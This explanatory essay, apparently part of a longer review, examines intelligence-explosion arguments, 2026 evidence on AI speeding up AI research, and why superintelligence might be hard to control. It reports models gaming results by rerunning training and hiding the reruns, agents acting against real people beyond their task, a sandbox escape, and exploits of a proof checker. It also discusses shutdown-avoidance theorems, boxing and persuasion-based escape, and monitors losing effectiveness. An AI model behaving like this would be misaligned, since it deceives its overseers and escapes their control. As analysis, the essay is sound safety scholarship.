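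The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence, which Chalmers defined as being at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse.
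4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

Every step depends on nothing preventing it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so his argument does not require a sudden change.

He supported the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise assumes that people will build human-level AI by a method they can extend. Having a child does not qualify, because it creates a human-level mind but gives the parents no way to create a more intelligent one. Machine learning fits much better, since developers extend their methods every year.

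The third premise is the vulnerable one. Chalmers reasoned that an AI slightly better than people would also be slightly better at designing AI, so it could build a successor better than itself, which could do the same. **This assumes that each gain in ability yields a proportional gain in the ability to design successors.** Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and recognised that an opponent could reject it.

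If a human-level machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later machine also improves on its designer by 10%, the fiftieth successor is more than 100 times as good as the first machine. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, each machine still improves on its designer, as Good expected, but there is no explosion, because none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

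### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a model of technological growth that replaces this all-or-nothing assumption with two numbers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A ∝ Rᵃ / Aᵇ

- a measures the returns to research effort. It is usually below 1, because people or programs working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
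- b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(a−b)

If a is greater than b, each improvement adds more research power than the next one requires, and progress speeds up. If b is greater, progress slows. When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(a−b), and the time to the next doubling changes by the inverse of that. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, it takes about 15% more. Here are the results if the first doubling takes 30 days:

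| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 28 days | 30 days | 34 days |
| Fifth doubling | 23 days | 30 days | 52 days |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 30 days | 104 days |
| Doublings completed in 360 days | 23 | 12 | 7 |

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so steadily that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 15 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it is the literal meaning of a "singularity". Nothing real can grow without limit, so b must eventually overtake a. The practical question is how far the software would improve before then. Even in the last column, the software becomes more than 100 times as efficient within a year because the first doubling is so quick.

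### Estimates of the returns

Whether progress speeds up depends on the ratio of a to b, which Eth and Davidson call *r*. They define it as the number of times software doubles in capacity for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. An *r* above 1 would produce what they call a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without any new hardware. Researchers can estimate the ratio from past human work, and most of these figures come from Epoch AI:

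| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last estimate is especially rough. It comes from dividing the typical improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year.

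These figures measure how much less computation or data a program needs for the same result. They mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training, so Eth and Davidson raise their estimate for AI to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more hardware and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. Both adjustments rely heavily on judgement, and the final range is consistent with a software explosion or with none. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and people do not slow progress.

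An *r* below 1 would not necessarily mean slow progress. In their example with *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. If the first takes a month, software capacity still grows about 30-fold in the first ten months. (Their calculation leaves out duplicated work, which is why the slowdown is steeper than in the table above.)

They see no reason to expect the limits of software to lie just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest AI models of early 2025 took nearly 100 times as many operations to train and could not do everything an adult can. If that comparison is fair, AI training could become at least 100 times as efficient. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, uses a fuller model that includes the distance to these limits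 as a separate quantity, since *r* should fall as software approaches them.

### Waiting for experiments and training runs

Artificial researchers would still need to test their ideas. If a laboratory has enough computers for 100 large experiments a month, having a thousand times as many researchers would help it choose those experiments more carefully but not run more of them. Past discoveries may have owed as much to growing computing power as to the people who made them. Developers could also look for algorithms that worked well on each new scale of hardware, and those easy discoveries would stop if the hardware stayed the same.

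Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need, and that small experiments can often replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Researchers could also focus on work that needs little computing, such as writing better instructions for a model or connecting it to useful tools. But if experiments are informative only when the test model is nearly as large as the best one, they will need more computing as the best models grow.

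Training a leading model also takes time, often several months. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they will fit into eight months. Developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, leaving less for making the model more capable. Eth and Davidson therefore think training time would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it.

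Faster chips would help with both problems, but somebody has to manufacture and install them. Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of physical work to dampen self-improvement.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

AI companies have plenty of evidence that AI does much of their work, but less evidence of how much this speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also says that the company has not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its successor without people, and does not consider it inevitable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents' total was still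 below the human total.

Researchers can produce more code without producing proportionally more research. In a July note, METR (2026) gave two possible explanations for the eightfold increase in code, which imply very different speed-ups in coding. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, so that researchers now spend their time on other tasks that limit their progress. Or the speed-up may be much smaller and the extra code more valuable.

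METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at results instead. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The opening summary of AP's report (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before, but omitted the limit to well-specified tasks.

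Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the main measure used, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

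*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also points out that the released models alone could be consistent with a single jump and no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

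METR's finding doesn't show that *r* is above 1. In the growth model, any increase in research effort makes progress faster. With a = 0.6, doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times as much effort, and AI assistance could provide that increase once without starting an explosion. To show that *r* is above 1, the pace would have to keep rising as the models improved, after allowing for growth in staff and hardware. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds, but one year of data isn't enough to tell whether it will.

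Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, Anthropic meets it if the company observes capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR had also concluded, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold,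 though it agreed that their catastrophic risks were low.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could complete a whole research project by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking two models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that technique or could use the internet, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 found no technique that improved performance.

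Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention its reruns in its report. Researchers would have to check every claim from such an assistant, which reduces the time it saves.

Two newer models probably knew the published technique from their training data, but did not fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried and gave up. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper, which suggests that having an idea and carrying it out are both still bottlenecks. The test covers only one technique, and companies have since released stronger models.

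METR's findings and Epoch's are compatible. A laboratory can work much faster with AI that writes code and runs experiments while people choose the questions and check the answers. The growth model's simple loop requires AI to choose the questions and check the answers too.

### The objections of Chollet and Thorstad

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that ability depends on circumstances as much as on brains. Most people with exceptional IQs do not solve exceptional problems, and a person raised without any culture could do very little. People owe most of their abilities to language, books, tools and one another. Chollet concluded that no single mind could design something much cleverer than itself, because such designs are the product of a civilisation rather than an individual.

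Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that same year that brains must matter a lot, since humans outdo chimpanzees in almost every environment. Modern AI also starts with much of civilisation's written knowledge, and a company can run thousands of copies of it. The research groups of 2026, in which many agents work alongside people, are much closer to Chollet's picture of a civilisation than to a lone genius. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger against a machine rewriting itself in isolation than against an AI company. Epoch's test partly supports his objection, since single agents working without people achieved little.

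Chollet also pointed out that self-reinforcing loops already exist. Scientists use discoveries to build better instruments, which lead to further discoveries. Yet he estimated that science progresses at a roughly steady rate, even though the effort put into it grows exponentially. Anthropic's progress, by contrast, has recently sped up, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. But the speed-up has lasted only about a year, and it was measured on an index whose points may not represent equal steps in ability.

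The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), accepts that AI may improve but doubts that its growth could accelerate for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. He considers the claim that it could extraordinary, and thinks it needs correspondingly strong evidence. He argues that ideas become harder to find, that one slow part of the process can hold back the rest, that physical resources run out, and that exponentially more computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance.

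Computer chips are a common example of ideas becoming harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. That is about four doublings of effort, while the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same period. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so *r* was well above 1 even though each researcher achieved less. Eth and Davidson give similar figures of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though they warn that these may be too high because manufacturing experience also reduced costs. The number of human researchers grew more slowly than chips improved, but the number of artificial researchers might keep pace, so falling productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

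Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Using an *r* estimated from past research means assuming that experiments, data and hardware keep pace with the researchers. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck is evidence against his view for the coming year, but outsiders cannot check the redacted analysis, and a year is a short time in which to test a hypothesis about sustained growth. The physical limits on computation are too distant to support his argument much, although electricity and chips could run short far sooner.

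The record on computing power partly supports him. Before the recent acceleration, leading models' index scores rose fairly steadily while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. But steady gains can have sudden effects once a system becomes good enough for a task, as the burst of mathematical proofs in 2026 suggests.

The case for an explosion now rests on some evidence as well as on arguments like Good's. A measured speed-up and the steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss are both consistent with an explosion, but also with a large, temporary boost. More measurements should help distinguish the two, but they will come late. In another note from July, METR (2026) calls the acceleration of capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric", since researchers can observe it only once a model has the new abilities.

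## Why a superintelligent system could be hard to control

If AI progress keeps speeding up, people will have less time to learn how to control the systems it produces. Control is people's practical ability to understand, correct, stop or redirect a system. Alignment is how closely a system's goals match what the people responsible for it intend. Some arguments that a superintelligent system could be hard to control assume it is poorly aligned, while others would apply even if its goals were good.

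The most pessimistic well-known view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome of building it with anything like current methods is human extinction. That conclusion depends on several claims that are easier to judge separately.

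### Goals do not follow from intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This claim, called the orthogonality thesis, is the best-known reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right and do it. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a poisoner needs as much as a doctor does. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

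AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale, makes the thesis easier to believe because it can be given any reward to maximize. It would plan just as well if it earned a point for each paperclip instead of each cured patient. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses AIXI to defend a narrower version of the thesis, and argues that physically possible superintelligent agents could also have essentially arbitrary goals.

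All of this concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for often arguing that hostile AI is possible and then writing as if they had shown it was likely. To know what is likely, one has to look at the goals that training produces.

AI agents have already failed in many small ways. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. The tomato agent's reward was badly chosen. The key collector's reward was fine, but the agent had learned a goal that matched it only in the training environment.

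Thorstad doubts that failures like these will grow into catastrophic ones, because language models understand instructions far better than those simple agents did. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

An answer like that shows that a model can identify what people find acceptable. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will act accordingly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has seen this in its own tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) refers to an earlier cybersecurity test in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, outside the limits of their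 task. This happened in a small number of runs and came nowhere near a catastrophe, so it weakens Thorstad's argument from understanding but doesn't refute his point about scale.

### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual case for an existential risk, here a threat to humanity's survival, to two premises:

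1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. A system with any level of intelligence could have any goals.

They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escaped human control would need *general* intelligence, the broad human kind, which includes stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, or to stop because something more important has come up. The claim that any goal is possible holds for *instrumental* intelligence, which finds good means to a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, no conclusion follows from combining them.

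Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. These thoughts already go far beyond the game, so Müller and Cannon ask why the program couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligent machine could consider changing its goal but would usually have no reason to do so. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer, so it keeps its goal. It might switch if a stronger AI threatened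 to destroy its paperclips unless it did, and promised to maintain a huge pile of them if it agreed, but only because switching would then leave more paperclips.

This reply works for an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal. Häggström concedes that moral realism could be a problem for the reply. If there are objective moral truths, and anyone who grasps them feels moved to act on them, a superintelligence might come to act well. Bostrom answers that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those truths.

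Today's models are poorly described as having a single fixed goal. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people reconsidering what they want, and they may well be able to revise their own priorities. If so, they could reason their way out of good goals as well as bad ones. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They claim only that no one has given a sound argument that superintelligence poses an existential risk.

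### Shared means to different goals

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that some of a superintelligence's behaviour is predictable even if it could have any goal. One of his examples is a computer whose only goal is to play the best possible chess. It would have reason to seek more computing power and a secure electricity supply, which would help it play better, and to avoid being switched off, because then it could not play at all. He called such tendencies "basic drives" and expected advanced systems to have them unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

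Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. He avoided the word "drive" because a person can have good reason to file a tax return without feeling any urge to. He discussed five such means:

- staying in existence, since most goals take time to achieve;
- keeping the same final goals, since an agent with new ones would stop working towards the old;
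- becoming more intelligent;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Even an agent with a modest goal might keep using resources. One that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count. It would stop only if it had something better to do or if checking had some downside for it. Bostrom also noted many qualifications. For example, an agent with reliable advisers may not need to be more intelligent, and one that arrives after its rivals have taken all the resources may have none left to acquire.

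*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model in which an agent moves between states of the world by choosing actions, and a reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a value. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments where somebody can shut the agent down have those symmetries.

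In a toy example, an agent can let people shut it down, which leaves it in a state called Off, or it can avoid shutdown, move to whichever of the states A, B or C it likes, and stay there. Assigning any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, to the four states in every possible way gives 24 goals.

| State with the highest value | Number of goals | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Allow shutdown |
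| A | 6 | Avoid shutdown |
| B | 6 | Avoid shutdown |
| C | 6 | Avoid shutdown |

Avoiding shutdown is best for 18 of the 24, or 75%. Off is only one of the four states that could be best, and the agent, which has no fear of death, can reach the other three only by staying on. With 99 other states instead of three, the share would be 99%. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), stresses that the general result also comes from the layout of the choices and does not assume human-like motives.

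The theorem is about the number of goals and doesn't show which of them training will produce. Suppose developers had a training method that, half the time, made a system value Off most whenever someone asked it to shut down. The system would then allow shutdown about half the time, however many alternatives there were. The theorem also assumes that agents choose perfectly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists later work on more realistic systems, including a 2023 paper in which Krakovna and Kramar argue that an agent that learns its goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But it also reports Turner's own warning that trained systems do not optimise reward, so a proof about ideal reward-maximisers may not apply to them.

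### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow thinks Bostrom wrongly infers that something is worth pursuing because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, a superintelligence whose only goal was to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

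Gallow then supposes that nobody knows anything about an agent's desires, treats them as drawn at random, and uses decision theory to see which choices become more likely. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, because the value of a gamble is an average, and an average is seldom the highest value available. The agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires and, as in the toy case, towards choices that give it more choices later.

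He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. The toy case favours staying switched on because shutdown leads to one state and survival to three, but not every real decision has that structure. The biases can also be weak. If an agent has ten options, a bias towards one of them may mean only that the agent's chance of choosing it is somewhat above 10%.

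In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that agents have even an instrumental reason to keep their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue one of its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. Häggström's example of a paperclip machine suggests an answer. The machine decides whether to change its goal while that goal is still to make paperclips, and judged by that goal, the change looks like a bad plan.

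Thorstad's main objection is that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show that a wide range of AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Many agents could find power useful, and even seek some of it, without going that far. Nearly everyone wants money, but far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Most people care about others and about fairness, and also find world domination unappealing.

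Instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as power, adds little danger unless a system already cares too little about people. But scruples aren't the only thing that restrains people. A would-be tyrant is about as clever as everyone else and needs thousands of helpers, who may refuse. A superintelligence might lack those restraints, so people's safety would depend more on its values. Even if most possible agents wouldn't be ruthless, one training run that went badly wrong might be enough to create the danger, because companies run huge numbers of copies of the same model.

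### Judging work that people cannot follow

Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Once they can't, the training rewards any answer that looks good to them, even if it is bad.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effect in 2024. They trained language models with a common method based on human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. The training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming tasks. More time would presumably have helped people catch errors, but it would help less with work they could not understand at all.

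Nobody can yet experiment on people supervising a superintelligence, so in 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, and compared it with the same strong model trained on correct ones. Their measure was

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

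The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, or 75% of the gap.

The students usually did better than their teachers. On language tasks, the largest student typically recovered about 25% when trained by the smallest teacher. This rose to nearly 80% when the team changed the training to let the student disagree with its teacher more confidently. The strong model had already learned a lot about these tasks from reading text, so even poor labels could point it towards what it knew. But the students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues warned that a future model might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a tiny model.

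Later work has tried to give weak judges more help. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers about a story the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale. The estimate was 52% in a debate game, but only about 10% when the overseer had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in a program. Debate seems to help a judge a good deal when the evidence is in the text, but it is less clear whether it helps when the judge could not understand the evidence.

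A weak judge is enough for some work. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm proofs it could never have found, as long as it has no bugs like the one agents exploited at the simulated mathematics conference. Other work has no formal test but gives quick results, as in chess, where people can see who won without understanding the moves.

Advice on a pension system is hard to check because the results take decades and nobody can see what would have happened under another policy. People already trust experts they can't check, such as surgeons, but surgeons have track records, colleagues who can spot their mistakes, and a reason to fear being sued. A superintelligence could also build up a track record, but the only colleagues able to spot its mistakes might be copies of itself.

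Monitoring a system while it works raises the same problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that monitoring matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended. The research it presents, also published as *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that it is now common to have one language model review another's actions, written reasoning or both, to block harmful actions in time. The researchers tracked the properties of models that make this possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a model did hide something, the people responsible would therefore be less likely to find out, though the weakening doesn't mean that any model is doing so.

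### Speed and the locked house

In 1993 Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited contact with the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought there was little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over several years of the prisoner's time. A year for the prisoner would last about 32 seconds for the masters, so a guard who left for ten minutes would give the prisoner 19 years alone.

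Speed helps a confined program search for a way to escape, but it doesn't create one if none exists. The people confining the program can also pause it, which a jailer can't do to a human prisoner. If they pause it after each message and take a month to study the message, it loses its speed advantage. Vinge reported that the engineer Eric Drexler believed people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely.

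A confined superintelligence might persuade the people guarding it to let it out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, played a confined AI in two text-only conversations, and both guards agreed to release him. He later played three more games, winning one and losing two. He never published what he said, and five games with volunteers are not much evidence. Still, the guards had agreed beforehand that their job was to refuse, and a superintelligence might be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

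Precautions can also make a system less useful. If people pause a system for a month after every message, it is safe but slow, and its owner's competitors may be less careful. Vinge similarly thought that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

The incidents of 2026 fit this worry fairly well. AISI's testers had given their agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, so the agents did not have to break out. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened that access and added real-time monitoring before resuming. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off, and that OpenAI paused training and testing of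 its most capable models in September. Both organisations noticed and responded, but neither was dealing with a superintelligence, and people can still more or less keep up with the systems involved.

### What computability theory rules out

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could guarantee to contain a superintelligence, because no program can decide in every case whether another program will do harm. Their proof goes roughly like this:

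1. Suppose there were a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, it always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program T. Write a new program that runs T and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether T finishes, for every possible T.
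5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

T might, for example, go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To determine whether the combined program was safe, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence, because the dangerous program in step 2 could be a few lines long. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem extends the same limit to almost any question about what programs in general do, yet engineers still verify particular programs. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't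 know". A careful laboratory could use such a checker to run only programs proved safe and refuse the rest, including some harmless ones.

The practical obstacles are different. The seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code that people had written to be verifiable. A leading AI model contains a vast number of learned values, and nobody knows how to prove much about what they will do together. Nobody has a formal definition of harm to use in such a proof, either. Better methods might overcome these obstacles, at least for systems that developers design with proof in mind.

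### Aligned but beyond control

Most of these arguments would no longer be convincing if developers could be sure that a system shared their aims. But on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

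Suppose a city lets an aligned superintelligence run its electricity, water and hospitals, and all three services improve. After ten years, the council wants to reverse one of the system's decisions, but nobody on the council can predict what would happen, and no one remembers how to run the grid. The council still has the legal right to switch the system off but has lost the practical ability to do so, even though the system never resisted.

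People might lose control even to an aligned system. If they wanted to stay in charge, the system would explain its plans, keep human staff trained and offer real choices. But its explanations would have to leave out most of its reasoning, and people could not check whether it had chosen fairly what to omit. They would also have to know that the system was aligned, which is hard to judge when the system is more capable than they are. How much the loss of control matters depends on what one values. Someone who cares only about how well people live might accept it, but someone who cares about self-government would not.

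Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity. According to Constantin, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and AISI's findings suggest that monitoring is getting harder.

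Constantin also points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen to one that didn't. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real limit if somebody enforced it, though nobody does for now. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which is also why it wants rules that bind everyone.

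### Whether intelligence brings power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the discussion should focus less on intelligence and more on power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have hardly any biological advantage over their ancient ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they expect human power to grow along with it. On this view, being more intelligent than every human would not by itself give a machine power.

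Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to hand over power slowly. However well a new system does on a test, a hospital will make it prove reliable at minor tasks before putting it in charge of patients. A system that understood "get some paperclips" as an order to seize the world's steel would fail at a small task long before anyone trusted it with a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on audits, restricted permissions, automatic cut-offs and human supervision than on getting a machine's goals exactly right. If a trading program can move only $10,000 a day, its owners can survive a mistake about its goals.

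Trials on small tasks catch a stupid or over-literal system more reliably than a clever one with the wrong goals. Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that an agent might cooperate only because cooperation served its goal, and would stop as soon as something else served it better. Banks have the same difficulty detecting embezzlers, who have often been model employees for years.

A capable system can also gain power without anyone's consent. One that is very good at finding security flaws can get into computers that nobody meant it to use, and one that is good at making money can pay people to help it. Some organisations also move faster than hospitals. AI companies, where a superintelligence would probably first appear, already let their models write much of their code and run experiments.

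Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the incidents of 2026 show ordinary controls working, since AISI and OpenAI found the problem, stopped, and tightened their security. Their argument is convincing against the idea that a machine would take over the world just by being clever enough. It is less reassuring if competing companies keep giving their systems more permissions, because people would then be handing over the power themselves.

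### Services instead of a single agent

Drexler, whose faith in confinement Vinge had rejected, argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that the usual arguments assume the wrong kind of machine, a single agent with its own long-term aims. AI could instead develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited job. One would draft designs for a bridge, another would calculate the loads and a third would estimate the cost. Each would stop once it delivered its result. Together, the services could do everything a superintelligence could, including developing new services, without any of them having long-term aims.

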